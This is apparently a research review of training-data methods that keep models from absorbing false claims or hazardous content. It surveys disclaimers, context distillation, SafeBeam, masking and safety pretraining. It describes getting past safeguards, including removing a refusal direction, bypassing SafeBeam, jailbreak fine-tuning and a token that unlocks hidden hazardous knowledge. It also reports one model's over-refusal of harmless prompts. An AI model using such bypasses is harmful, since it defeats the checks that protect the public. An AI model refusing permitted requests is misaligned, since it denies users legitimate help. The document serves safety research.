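All the direct tests of disclaimers used narrow fine-tuning, which trains a model on a large amount of text about a narrow subject. Alex Cloud and Stewart Slocum, who also led the disclaimer experiments, warn in *narrow finetuning is different* that the loss doesn't constrain most of the model's behaviour in this setting, which can make the model act oddly. Pretraining covers far more of what a model might later have to do.

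*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that narrowly trained models also encode a lot of information about the training topic while processing unrelated text. Mixing in unrelated data or using a smaller training set reduced these traces, which suggests they come from overfitting. Such models may be poor stand-ins for models with broader training.

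Overfitting probably isn't the main reason a model believes the claim. Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 8,000 false documents about a claim, mixed with increasing amounts of ordinary web text. The added text made the topic less prominent in the model's activations, but the model still believed the claim. The documents had no labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether disclaimers would work better when the documents are mixed with other text.

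Pretraining could help labels work in two ways. First, it usually includes unlabelled text on the same subject. A corpus with a labelled story about Sheeran's gold medal would also contain reports naming the real winner, so the model would be trained on the right answer too. Second, pretraining would include many labelled falsehoods along with text that contradicts them, and similar training taught models what the tags meant in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments. However, the models in the disclaimer experiments had already been pretrained, and whatever that had taught them about disclaimers didn't stop them from learning the false claims during fine-tuning.

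Batch size might also matter. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that learned tags had less effect with larger batches, and pretraining uses very large ones. But their largest batches held essentially the whole dataset, while a pretraining batch is a tiny part of the corpus, so it isn't clear that the finding applies to pretraining.

The failure rates in these experiments therefore shouldn't be taken as estimates for pretraining. The argument from the training loss does apply to pretraining. If a claim appears only under labels, and no other text bears on it, pretraining constrains the model's answer without a label no more than fine-tuning does. Training a small model from scratch on invented facts could test this, with some false claims appearing only under a label and others also contradicted in unlabelled text.

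## Methods that change the training signal instead of the text

When a model trains on labelled articles about the Ostermere clock, the loss covers the words of the articles but not the model's later answers to users' questions about the clock. A developer who controls the training code can add a loss on answers to such questions, alter the gradients that an article produces, or skip the loss on particular words. The developer still has to mark which text is false or risky, but the training code uses the mark, so the model doesn't have to work out what a header implies for the paragraphs below it.

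### Distilling a prompt into the weights

Models use a label much more reliably when it is in their prompt than when it was in their training data. Context distillation takes advantage of this. In the version that *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) defines, a teacher and a student are the same model. Both receive a question x, but only the teacher also receives some extra context c. At each token t of an answer y, training reduces the divergence

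D(teacher(· | x, c, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), student(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

between their probabilities for the next token. Once this is close to zero, the student answers without the context much as the teacher answers with it. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, presented this as a general way to build instructions, examples and step-by-step reasoning into a model's weights.

Penman applied the idea to false documents and called it in-context distillation. For the Ostermere clock it would go like this:

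1. Write questions about the content of the articles, such as whether the town hall clock keeps good time.
2. Put them to a teacher whose prompt says that the content is fictional, and record its answers.
3. Train the student on the articles, and at the same time train it to match the teacher's probabilities on those questions, without the prompt.

The student's loss has a part for each kind of training:

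loss = loss on the documents + β × KL(teacher, student)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets the weight given to the answers. Penman tried β at 0.5, 1 and 2 and found little difference. The trained model treated the claim as false in 90% of its answers about Ed Sheeran's Olympic medal and in all of its answers about the invented dentist, far more often than models trained with disclaimers.

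This success is unsurprising, since the student is trained directly to answer questions about the claim. But a developer has to prepare that training separately for every subject. Penman estimated that the 74 novelists and mixed inventions would need about 1,000 more questions, and didn't run the method on them.

Penman's student learns from answers the teacher wrote. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the student writes the answers itself and learns from the teacher's probabilities at each step, which makes training more like ordinary use. This might help with false claims, because a student that began to assert one would be corrected at that point.

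### Goggles

In July 2026, Penman proposed doing most of this work once, in advance, and storing the result in a small network that developers could reuse on new documents. The network is called Goggles. It edits the gradients that reach the two matrices of a LoRA adapter, A and B. The documents carry no label, and the loss is the ordinary one. At training step k,

adapterₖ = Adam(adapterₖ₋₁, gₖ + rₖ)

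where gₖ is the ordinary gradient, rₖ is the correction from Goggles, and Adam is the usual algorithm for turning a gradient into a change of weights. Without rₖ, this is plain fine-tuning, and the model would come to believe the documents.

To compute the correction, Goggles takes three inputs for every token at each place where the adapter acts: the activations going in, the gradient coming back, and the adapter's current output. It compresses them into a short vector, which two small subnetworks use to produce two more vectors. Multiplying these gives a matrix of the same shape as A, and a similar product gives one for B. Goggles averages the matrices over the document's tokens and adds the result to the gradient.

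A newly created Goggles has no effect, because its corrections start at zero. Penman trains it with one loop inside another:

1. In the inner loop, a fresh adapter trains for 20 steps on documents about an invented subject, while Goggles corrects each gradient.
2. The resulting model answers questions about the subject and some unrelated questions. A frozen teacher, prompted to treat the subject as fictional, supplies the answers to aim for.
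3. The outer loop measures how far the model is from the teacher on both kinds of question, KL(claim) + λ KL(unrelated), with λ set to 1. The second term discourages Goggles from changing the rest of the model's behaviour.
4. The training code replays a few of the inner steps and works backwards through them to find how different corrections would have reduced this loss. It then adjusts Goggles, leaving the language model as it was.
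5. The adapter either continues for another 20 steps or starts again from scratch, and the process repeats until the outer loop has run 700 times.

The outer loop is also context distillation, but it trains Goggles instead of the model. Penman found that the inner runs had to start short and grow slowly to a maximum of 300 steps, because every faster schedule made the training diverge. A version of Goggles trained only on 20-step runs scored 0.15 on the Sheeran claim and ruined the model's general abilities.

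With the finished Goggles, the model treated the claim as false in 0.94 of answers about Sheeran (0.90 in Penman's appendix), 0.76 about the dentist, 0.89 about the novelists and 0.94 about the mixed inventions. With disclaimers, the average had been about 0.09. In-context distillation did better than Goggles on the dentist and about as well on Sheeran, so the advantage of Goggles is convenience, since a developer can apply it to a new set of documents without writing any questions.

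### What counts as success for Goggles

A model can get a high score and still have learned the documents. In one of Penman's examples, the model recalls the planted details about an invented polymer and adds that they are fictional. If asked about the Ostermere clock, a model trained this way would probably answer that it runs eleven minutes fast in a made-up story. Disclaimers in the text rarely led to such answers.

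However, the score counts any coherent answer that treats the content as false, whether or not the model can recall the details. Qwen3-8B already tends to classify unknown names as fictional, so a Goggles that simply stopped the model from learning about the novelists might also have scored fairly well. A separate test of how many planted details each model could repeat would show whether this happened.

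Penman's second version of Goggles provides some indirect evidence that the model learned from the documents. Its teacher had a prompt saying that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had planted the documents to see whether a model would absorb false claims. The documents didn't mention Redwood. After training on them, the model rejected the claim in 99% of answers about Sheeran and 90% of answers about the dentist. It named Redwood in 79% of the answers that rejected the dentist claim, which every dentist question brought up. The figure was 10% for Sheeran, where many questions didn't bring up the claim, and zero on neutral questions. To mention Redwood so selectively, the model must have learned enough from the documents to recognise the planted subject.

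Side effects were small. Scores on two general benchmarks, TruthfulQA and GPQA, stayed within measurement error. Penman also checked whether the model had begun to doubt true facts connected with the invented subjects. Its answers shifted by 0.007 with the ordinary Goggles, 0.003 with plain fine-tuning, and 0.033 with the Redwood version, where the whole shift came from questions about whether something was real.

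The adapters' largest singular value, which measures how strongly a matrix can stretch its input, averaged 43, against 3.5 after plain fine-tuning. Nearly all of the change lay along a single direction. Goggles may train the model to produce one strong "this is fictional" response that the planted subjects trigger. Penman capped the value at 3.35 in the long runs without visibly harming the results, so a value that large wasn't necessary.

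The effect also seems to last. The long runs had more than twice as many steps as any run in Goggles' own training, and the share of answers rejecting the claim rose early and stayed high. Goggles was active throughout, so these runs alone are weak evidence that the model would keep its new answers without it. But Penman also reports a harder test, in which the new answers persisted through further fine-tuning that pushed the model back towards the claim, while earlier methods lost their effect. At least one training method therefore appears to reach a stable solution in which the model respects the label, which counts against the suggestion that such solutions are unstable.

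These results all come from one author and one model with 8 billion parameters. Penman tested Goggles only with LoRA adapters, and each new kind of adapter or message to the model requires training another Goggles. The test documents also resembled its training documents, which included other subjects from the same collection as Sheeran and the dentist, and other invented subjects described in a paragraph with five paraphrases. The results therefore show that Goggles works on new claims in familiar formats.

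Another weakness is Goggles' dependence on the learning rate. Penman says that Goggles has no effect if the learning rate is lower than it was during Goggles' training. The short tests used the same rate as that training, but the long tests succeeded at a rate ten times lower, which Penman calls standard for LoRA, so the number of steps probably matters too. Penman guesses that Goggles needs a certain amount of "pressure" from training before it takes effect. A developer would need to know how much, because if Goggles failed, the model would believe the documents.

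Penman tested both methods by scoring answers to questions. Tian and Rizoiu's guessing game showed that such answers can be poor predictors of decisions that depend on the same fact, so Penman's scores may not show how either method affects those decisions.

### Leaving risky words out of the loss

Selective loss addresses a different problem. Developers often remove toxic or copyrighted text from pretraining data so that a model won't produce it, but this also makes the model worse at recognising such text. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) introduces SLUNG, or "Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate", which keeps the text in the model's context and changes the loss on its risky tokens. (A different Wang and colleagues set out synthetic document fine-tuning.)

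A classifier or some other rule first gives every token a mark lᵢ, which is 1 for a risky token and 0 for any other. The loss on a document is then

L = − Σᵢ [ (1 − lᵢ) log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) + lᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

For ordinary tokens, this is the usual loss. For risky tokens, there are two choices of f:

- With f = 0, the loss masks the risky text, just as Sutradhar and Roger masked their tag.
- With f = log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the risky token, training makes the token less likely. This is called unlikelihood loss. The penalty is only 0.01 when the model gives the token a probability of 1%, but 2.3 when the probability is 90%.

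Either way, the risky tokens remain in the context when the model predicts the ordinary tokens after them. If an insult comes before a calm reply, the model can predict the reply better by representing what the insult meant, and training rewards it for doing so.

For their toxicity experiment, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues started from a checkpoint saved shortly before the end of pretraining for OLMo 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They reran the last 1,020 steps, about 4 billion tokens, and replaced roughly 5% of the text with Reddit documents that had failed the toxicity filter for OLMo's original data. A classifier scored each sentence for toxicity. The masked version skipped the loss on 115 million tokens in sentences rated definitely or possibly toxic. The unlikelihood version penalised only the 34 million tokens in definitely toxic sentences, because penalising the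 possibly toxic ones had slightly harmed the model.

The researchers measured how toxic the models' continuations of 2,000 prompts were, and how well a simple classifier could detect toxic comments using the models' activations. Ordinary training on the Reddit documents improved detection but made the continuations much more toxic. Both SLUNG versions improved detection more than ordinary training did, and their continuations were much less toxic. Training on only the harmless Reddit sentences didn't improve detection, so the gain came from the toxic text. SLUNG's advantage remained after instruction tuning.

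The unlikelihood version predicted harmless Reddit text slightly worse than a model trained only on the harmless sentences, with a perplexity of 17.91 against 17.19 (lower is better). The masked version scored 17.14. Penalising some of a community's sentences apparently made the model less likely to write like that community, even in harmless text. The masked version's results also worsened less as the researchers added more toxic text.

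### Authors the model doesn't name

The second SLUNG experiment comes closer to testing whether a model learns facts. Its data came from TOFU, a set of questions and answers about fictional authors. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 1B on the answers alone and marked only the authors' names as risky. They then asked the model the questions and had GPT-4o judge its replies.

| Training | Replies containing an author's name | Fully correct | At least partly correct |
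| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Names masked | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Names penalised | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The untrained model used names so often because it copied them from the questions. The SLUNG models answered with "he" or "she" instead. When asked what the invented author Roshni Rahman is best known for, the model trained with masking correctly replied that "she" writes chick lit. It had learned to connect the name with the genre, even though it never had to predict the name.

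Training applied the normal loss to the facts, so the models learned them. Masking removed a word from their answers and left most of the information in place, although they got somewhat fewer answers fully right than the model with ordinary training. The sample questions in the paper all contain the author's name, so the first column mainly shows whether a model repeats a name from its prompt, not whether it could name an author from a description.

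Masking keeps information out of a model better when the surrounding text doesn't reveal it. Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Surprise Masking*, planted 100 private values, such as account IDs and recovery credentials, in code used to fine-tune a 20-billion-parameter model. Their method masks any stretch of text to which a reference model assigns a low enough probability. An attacker who had about the first three quarters of a value and 128 attempts could recover 66.3% of the values after ordinary training, but only 2.3% after the strongest masking.

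A model can infer a masked claim from the rest of an article, whereas it can't infer the end of a random credential from the code around it. If a developer masked "eleven minutes" in the Ostermere articles but left in a sentence about visitors who trust the clock and always reach the ferry early, the model would still learn that the clock runs fast. Tyagi and colleagues similarly warn that a model trained with their method may learn masked information through context or repetition.

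Their method also can't find false claims for the developer. When they used the same kind of score to separate fabricated citations from real ones, it did no better than chance, since plausible falsehoods are almost by definition unsurprising.

### Removing the information

The result of masking depends on how much the developer masks. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models from scratch and excluded from the loss every token that a classifier judged medical. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for knowledge that developers might want to keep out of a model. With the facts masked as well as the names, their largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one response began, "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Performance on science questions outside biology and medicine didn't suffer.

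The masked models still apparently learned something about medicine from reading medical words to predict the text around them, as Rathi and Radford had thought they might. The researchers trained another set of models with the medical tokens also replaced by a placeholder, so that these models never saw them. They then fine-tuned both sets on medical papers until each model predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model did. The largest models needed roughly four times as much text after replacement as after masking alone.

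*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets a model learn from marked text and then discards what it learned. The training code reserves some of the model's parameters for marked text, which can change no others. While the model trains on other text, the code sets the reserved parameters to zero so that the model learns to work without them. At the end, the developer sets them to zero permanently. This is meant to delete the information, including any that the model would otherwise have kept without showing it in its answers.

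In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) remove medical documents from the pretraining data and also train the model against them. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they take one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. This resembles SLUNG's unlikelihood loss, applied to whole documents. Restoring a one-billion-parameter model's ability to predict medical papers then took 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning, about 20 times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone. But 2.09 million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining text.

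These methods would lead to different answers about the Ostermere clock. The table shows how a model that had learned about the clock only from the false articles would probably reply if each method worked as intended.

| Method | Likely answer when a user asks whether the clock keeps good time | What the method removes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In-context distillation or Goggles | It runs eleven minutes fast in a fictional story | Assertion of the claim as true |
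| Selective loss on "eleven minutes" | It runs fast, with no figure or a guess | Particular wording |
| Masking every token about the clock | The model doesn't know, or makes something up | Most of the information |
| Reserved parameters, later set to zero | The model doesn't know, or makes something up | The information |
| Training against the articles | The model doesn't know, or makes something up | The information, with some resistance to relearning it |

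For a false claim, the most useful model is arguably one that knows the claim and knows it is false. It can correct a user who has heard the claim, while a model that knows nothing about the subject might accept the user's version. A dangerous procedure works however the model labels it, so in that case it is better for the model not to know the procedure.

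## Warning tags and rewritten harmful text in pretraining

Developers can also add warnings to harmful text before pretraining, so that a model is trained on both together from the start. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rewrote harmful web pages to include explanations and warnings, and also inserted a special tag into harmful passages. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters from scratch on this text, along with ordinary web pages, code and mathematics.

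They judged the models mainly by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests a model fulfils in a safety test. A low rate means that a model usually refuses or gives a harmless answer, but it doesn't measure how much the model learned from the harmful text.

### Rewriting harmful pages

Maini and colleagues first gave every page a safety score from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). GPT-4o-mini scored a sample using a detailed rubric. Two cheaper models then scored the corpus, and the researchers used the higher score because they preferred flagging harmless pages to missing harmful ones.

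The researchers left pages with a score of 0 unchanged. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3, a step the researchers call recontextualization. They considered pages with scores of 4 and 5 too toxic for this, so a model turned those pages into dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant refuses and explains why. The model then turned the dialogues into articles with a moral lesson. The rewritten pages alone came to more than 100 billion tokens.

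The rewriting prompts specify formats such as a podcast, a textbook chapter or a conversation between a parent and a child, usually aimed at middle school students. Most require the rewrite to keep all the core ideas, explain next to each sensitive idea why it is sensitive, and make every sentence safe when read alone. An early prompt for only a summary with a warning at the top produced text that left out critical details. The researchers got better results by requesting a teacher's script and adding the instruction "Retain as much knowledge as possible".

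One example is a page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, rewritten as a conversation between a child and a parent. The child asks about the picture, and the parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of American history connected to racism. The opening adds moral context that the original lacked, but it doesn't mention Duluth or 1920. The researchers inspected examples like this one to improve their prompts, but they don't report what share of the facts the rewrites kept.

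A rewrite changes much more than a disclaimer does because it replaces the original text. Each rewritten sentence must be safe on its own, which makes the rewrite similar to the corrected bushfire posts in Tian and Rizoiu's experiment, from which models mostly learned the right story. Rewriting works well for history, where the facts and the warning can appear in the same sentence.

Rewriting works less well for instructions. Suppose a web page explains that anyone can stop the Ostermere clock by wedging a broom behind the minute hand. A rewrite might repeat the method and add that using it is wrong because people will miss the ferry. A model trained on that rewrite still learns how to stop the clock. If the rewrite leaves out the broom, the model doesn't learn the method, but only because the method is no longer in the text. The prompts require both completeness and safety, so whether a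 particular procedure stays in the text depends on which requirement the rewriting model follows when they conflict.

### The harmfulness tag

The tag is a single special token that marks potentially unsafe content. Maini and colleagues inserted it at random positions in harmful text, at 5% of the text's length, and never in safe text. A 500-token passage contains about 25 copies. If each position has a 5% chance of a tag, there is a 95% chance that at least one appears in the first 60 tokens, so the model predicts nearly all of the passage with a tag in its context. The researchers also tried 3% and 10%, but 5% gave the lowest attack success rate.

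Unlike the masked tags in some earlier experiments, this one counts towards the loss. The model therefore learns to predict where the tag is likely to appear, which means learning to recognise harmful text. *Safe Beam Search*, or SafeBeam, uses this ability when the model writes an answer. Ordinary beam search develops several partial answers at once and keeps the most probable. SafeBeam adds a check at every step:

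1. Extend each partial answer with several likely next tokens.
2. For each extended answer y, compute p(tag | prompt, y), the probability that the next token would be the tag.
3. Discard the half of the answers with the highest tag probability.
4. Keep the most probable of the rest, and repeat.

SafeBeam ranks the candidates only against one another, so it always discards half, even if all of them are harmless, and always keeps some, even if all of them are harmful. Anyone with a copy of the weights can also bypass it by switching to ordinary decoding.

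A tag is only as accurate as the classifier that assigns it. On a held-out sample, the combined score flagged about three quarters of the pages that GPT-4o-mini had rated 3 or higher. False alarms may be a bigger problem. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) scored a different corpus with a classifier that Maini and colleagues had released, then checked 975 documents that scored 5. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with that score for only 2.7% of them and judged 61% benign. The false alarms included safety data sheets and source code. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' models ignored tags that carried no information about reliability, so tagging this much harmless text may teach a model less than accurate tagging would.

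### How much each change helped

After pretraining, Maini and colleagues gave every model the same kind of instruction tuning, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. Almost all attacks then failed, whatever text the model had been pretrained on. The differences appeared after further fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Such harmless fine-tuning often weakens a model's refusals. The researchers' main measure of each change was the models' attack success rate on four standard sets of harmful requests after this fine-tuning.

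| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Raw text with all safety scores | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| All of these, plus harmfulness tags | About 8% |

Training on only the safest text made the model somewhat easier to attack. The researchers attribute this to the model never seeing harmful text and so never learning how to respond to it. Adding the rewritten pages cut the attack success rate by about 10 percentage points, and adding the refusals and moral lessons cut it by nearly 14 more. More than half of the drop from 43.8% to 20.0% therefore came from text that demonstrates refusing or explains why refusing is right, rather than from adding warnings to existing pages.

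The tags themselves may account for only part of the drop from 20.0% to about 8%, because the training data also changed in other ways. To use the tags, the researchers apparently put harmful pages back into training in their original wording. They also added some tagged harmful answers to the instruction tuning.

The decoding method may account for another part. The models in the first five rows had no tag for SafeBeam to use, so their figures can't depend on it. For the tagged model, a chart in the paper shows ordinary decoding and SafeBeam separately, but the text doesn't specify which gave 8%. The same uncertainty applies to the attack success rates measured straight after pretraining, which were 44% for the standard model and 11% for the safety-trained one. The paper does say that the safety-trained model was much safer at that stage even without SafeBeam.

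Maini and colleagues also tried introducing the tag only during instruction tuning, and that model had an attack success rate of about 30% after the mathematics fine-tuning. They conclude that a model needs to see the tag in pretraining. The comparison probably overstates the tag's contribution, because this model had standard pretraining and so also lacked the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons.

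A model can also reach a low attack success rate by refusing too many requests. Maini and colleagues found no sign of this on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful. But when Minder and colleagues tested the released model, SafeLM, on two other sets of harmless prompts, it refused 33.2% of them, compared with 13.6–17.2% for their own models of the same size. When they applied their own instruction tuning to SafeLM's pretrained version, its refusals of harmless prompts fell to 17.3%, but its attack success rate rose.

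### When to introduce the warnings

Several of the same researchers later studied timing in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). They pretrained four 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. One trained from the start on a mixture that included the rewritten pages, refusals and tagged text. Two others trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of training, then switched to the mixture. The fourth trained on safe text throughout. The researchers also repeated the comparison without the tags.

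They tested each model with ordinary sampling and with SafeBeam. The table shows which starting point gave the lowest attack success rate.

| Test | Best start with ordinary sampling | Best start with SafeBeam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight after pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| With attack text optimised against the model | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

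Training on safe text throughout pretraining gave the worst result immediately afterwards, which agrees with the earlier finding. In the optimised attacks in the last row, a search algorithm chooses a string of tokens to add to the request to make the model comply.

Introducing the tags early mostly helps SafeBeam, probably because the method needs a model that predicts the tag accurately, and a model that sees the tag from the beginning gets more practice. Sam and colleagues found supporting evidence when they trained simple classifiers on the models' activations to separate safe pages from harmful ones. The classifiers did best when the tags had been there from the start, so tagging had made the models represent harmful text more distinctly. That is useful for steering and monitoring a model, but it isn't evidence that the model learned less from the text.

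It is less clear why a delay helps with ordinary sampling. The researchers suggest that a model may need to learn basic language and facts before warnings can have a lasting effect, but they didn't test this. Models that started seeing rewritten and tagged text earlier also saw more of it, but quantity can't be the whole explanation, because more of this text didn't consistently make a model safer.

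### Compliance and knowledge

Neither Maini and colleagues nor Sam and colleagues tested whether their models could recall the hazardous content of the pages they had tagged or rewritten. Their safety tests measure compliance, which is whether a model does what a harmful request asks. A rough way to break down the score is

attack success rate = P(model attempts the task) × P(judge counts the attempt as harmful)

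The model's knowledge affects only the second factor. A model that could answer every request perfectly but refuses 92% of them scores 8%, even though it still has all the knowledge a determined attacker might want. A model that attempts 80% of the requests also scores 8% if it has lost so much knowledge that only one attempt in ten counts as harmful.

The second factor is also a weak test of knowledge. Maini and colleagues prompt the judge to decide whether an answer is a clear and substantial example of the requested behaviour, but not whether its information is correct. Many harmful requests can also be answered without special information. The paper's sample of harmful answers, from a standard model of the same size, includes an invented news story about a president's drug habit and a campaign to mock fat people. Any model that writes fluently and doesn't refuse can produce these.

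Both teams did test general knowledge. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Maini and colleagues' model scored 35.2% after training on raw text and 33.3% with the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons. Sam and colleagues used a harder version without worked examples. Their model scored 12.7% when the changes began at the start of pretraining and 6.0% when it saw only safe text, so the rewritten and tagged pages may have taught it facts that the safe pages didn't contain. These results suggest the methods preserve ordinary knowledge fairly well. Whether they also preserve hazardous knowledge is untested, but rewriting is supposed to keep information, and tagging doesn't remove any.

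Models this small may not have much hazardous knowledge to measure. All of Maini and colleagues' models scored between 27% and 29% on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, which is barely better than guessing. Sam and colleagues note that their broad notion of safety probably needs more work to cover specific dangerous capabilities, such as those in biological weapons or cybersecurity.

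### Comments inside harmful documents

Minder and colleagues used larger models and a method that makes it easier to distinguish compliance from knowledge. They pretrained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens and inserted comments into about a tenth of the documents. Half of the text in these documents came from harmful pages and half from harmless ones. The comments averaged 53 tokens and were written in the first person, as if by an assistant reflecting on the text so far in light of a written list of values.

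The training code prevents the rest of the document from drawing on the comment. The loss therefore has two separate parts:

L = − Σ log p(document token | earlier document tokens) − Σ log p(comment token | document so far, comment so far)

The first part equals the loss for the same document without a comment. The comments can still affect what the model learns, because both parts adjust the same weights, but the model can't use them as a label while it predicts the harmful text.

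The comments nevertheless made models comply less. Every version with comments had a lower attack success rate than a model trained on the unmodified text and a model trained without any loss on the harmful pages. One version was trained identically to the model with unmodified text until the last stage, when it went through the annotated documents again with a loss on the comments alone. It resisted attacks at least as well as the model that had seen comments from the beginning. Because it had already learned from the harmful pages without any warning, its lower attack success rate can't mean that warnings had stopped it from learning them. It might have forgotten some of the content during the last stage, but that stage wasn't meant to cause forgetting, and the versions with a final comment stage lost only a little general capability.

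The researchers then disabled refusals by removing a direction associated with refusal from the models' activations. All the models lost their resistance to attacks, and those trained with comments lost the most. The judge scored answers by how much practical help they gave towards the harmful goal, and didn't lower the score for disclaimers or fictional framing. The models could evidently still give this kind of help.

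Ordinary fine-tuning had a similar effect. After training on educational chemistry text, the models' attack success rate on one set of direct requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Adding comments from the start of pretraining gave no clear protection against this rise. Mixing in one of the earlier safety examples for every 20 chemistry examples brought the rate back to about 2%.

Starting early did affect the models' choices in moral dilemmas. The model that saw comments from the beginning chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than the unmodified model, while adding comments only in the last stage brought no such improvement. The timing of a warning may therefore matter more for a model's values than for its willingness to answer harmful requests.

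### A test of both

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, measured compliance and hazardous knowledge in the same models. They continued pretraining finished chat models on 5,000 documents from a collection of hazardous biology papers and twice as many general documents. An automatic score rated about 40% of the sentences in the biology papers as hazardous. They put a special token before each sentence rated as hazardous and excluded the token from the loss.

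They then fine-tuned the models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the hazardous material. The models learned to give the answer when the token was at the start of it, and they learned from 500 of the same questions to refuse when the token was missing. A company offering the model as an online service would leave the token out.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B on a separate benchmark of hazardous biology and on ordinary biology questions.

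| Model | Hazardous questions answered correctly | Hazardous questions refused | Ordinary biology answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 79.2% | 0.0% | 89.6% |
| After training, without the token | 10.1% | 86.3% | 66.4% |
| After training, with the token | 80.4% | 0.0% | 84.9% |

Without the token, the model might seem to have lost most of its hazardous knowledge, but adding that one token brought all of it back. The researchers intended this, since they wanted the model to keep the knowledge but refuse to share it with the public. Users couldn't unlock the answers by typing the token into a question, but the method isn't meant to stop attackers who have the weights.

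Marking the documents helped. When the token appeared only in fine-tuning, the model answered 36.9% of the hazardous questions correctly without it, compared with 17.9% when the documents had been marked too. (These figures come from a different prompt format than the table's.) The model seems to have learned from the marks which subjects to refuse.

Lee and colleagues also found that models with more hazardous knowledge refused more precisely. They varied the share of correct answers in the fine-tuning questions from 30% to 100% and measured how well each model limited its refusals to hazardous questions. Models that kept more hazardous knowledge under the token were better at answering related harmless questions, with a rank correlation of 0.54 across 24 runs. This could help explain why the models trained on only the safest text did badly in the other studies. It also gives developers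 who want precise refusals a reason to leave the knowledge in place.

The original model already answered 79.2% of the hazardous questions before anyone marked a document. The experiment therefore shows that marking and refusal training can hide knowledge a model already has. It does not show what would happen if the marks were there when the model first learned that knowledge, and Lee and colleagues say that marking text from the start of pretraining remains to be tested.

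Minder and colleagues prepared part of such a test. They added a small set of documents to their pretraining text, some describing invented scientific worlds, and varied how many carried comments. They planned to measure how far the models treated the invented science as true, but they didn't run the tests. The training data, which includes these documents, and the models are public, so another team could run them. The results would show what the models learned from commented documents in pretraining, although the comments couldn't act as context for the claims that followed them. A test of the harmfulness tag would need similar invented facts in tagged passages, and a matching model trained on the same passages without the tag.

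## What this implies for warnings around weapons-relevant procedures

A developer who finds instructions for making a weapon in a pretraining corpus can delete them, or keep them and add a warning. Keeping them preserves any useful science around them, and the model may learn to disapprove of the instructions. But disclaimers did little to stop models from learning plausible false claims, and a danger warning may do even less because, unlike a disclaimer, it doesn't contradict the text it accompanies.

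### "False" and "dangerous"

Imagine two articles about the Ostermere clock. One claims that the clock runs eleven minutes fast, under a header that calls the claim false. The other explains how to stop the clock by wedging a broom behind the minute hand, under a header that calls the method dangerous. Suppose training works perfectly and the model accepts both headers. The argument against relying on the danger warning goes like this:

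1. "False" contradicts the text below it. A model that accepts the header has to reject the claim about the eleven minutes.
2. "Dangerous" is consistent with the text below it. The broom threatens the clock only if the method works, so the warning implies that the instructions are right.
3. Instructions work equally well whether or not the reader approves of them.
4. A model that accepts the danger warning therefore still knows how to stop the clock, and has an extra reason to think the method works.
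5. Any protection has to come from what the model does when somebody asks for the method.

The second premise has exceptions. A warning about a quack remedy may mean that the remedy does nothing, and some warnings mean that a procedure will probably injure whoever tries it. But people worry about weapon instructions mainly because the instructions might work.

A model learns the method whether it ignores the warning label or accepts it. Accepting the label only adds reservations about the method, so the argument doesn't depend on labels failing.

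The table applies the two labels to the four meanings of "learning a fact", assuming each label works as well as possible.

| What the model might do | "False", on the claim about the time | "Dangerous", on the method with the broom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Store the association | Possible, and mostly harmless | Possible, and leaves the method in the weights |
| Assert the content as true | No | Yes, and correctly |
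| Recall the content with its label | It mentions a false story about the clock | It explains the method and adds that it is dangerous |
| State the content on request | Harmless if it adds that the claim is false | Gives the method away, so the model has to refuse |

A danger warning can change attribution and willingness. The change in attribution offers little protection here, since a user who wants to stop the clock can ignore the added caution. Willingness can change a great deal while recall stays the same. Lee and colleagues, who marked hazardous sentences with a special token, also tested their method on open questions without answer options. The original model answered 42.7% of the hazardous questions correctly. After the marking, refusal training and further training against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), the model answered only 1.3% correctly, but 43.6% when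 the researchers supplied the token.

A warning might weaken learning as a side effect, as distrusted tags and disclaimers on egregious claims did. This is unlikely to happen with accurate instructions, because they don't conflict with basic science or with other documents. A warning that regularly comes before dense technical text could even help the model learn that text, as Allen-Zhu and Li's token did for useful biographies, though their token wasn't a warning.

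### An inference from harmless claims

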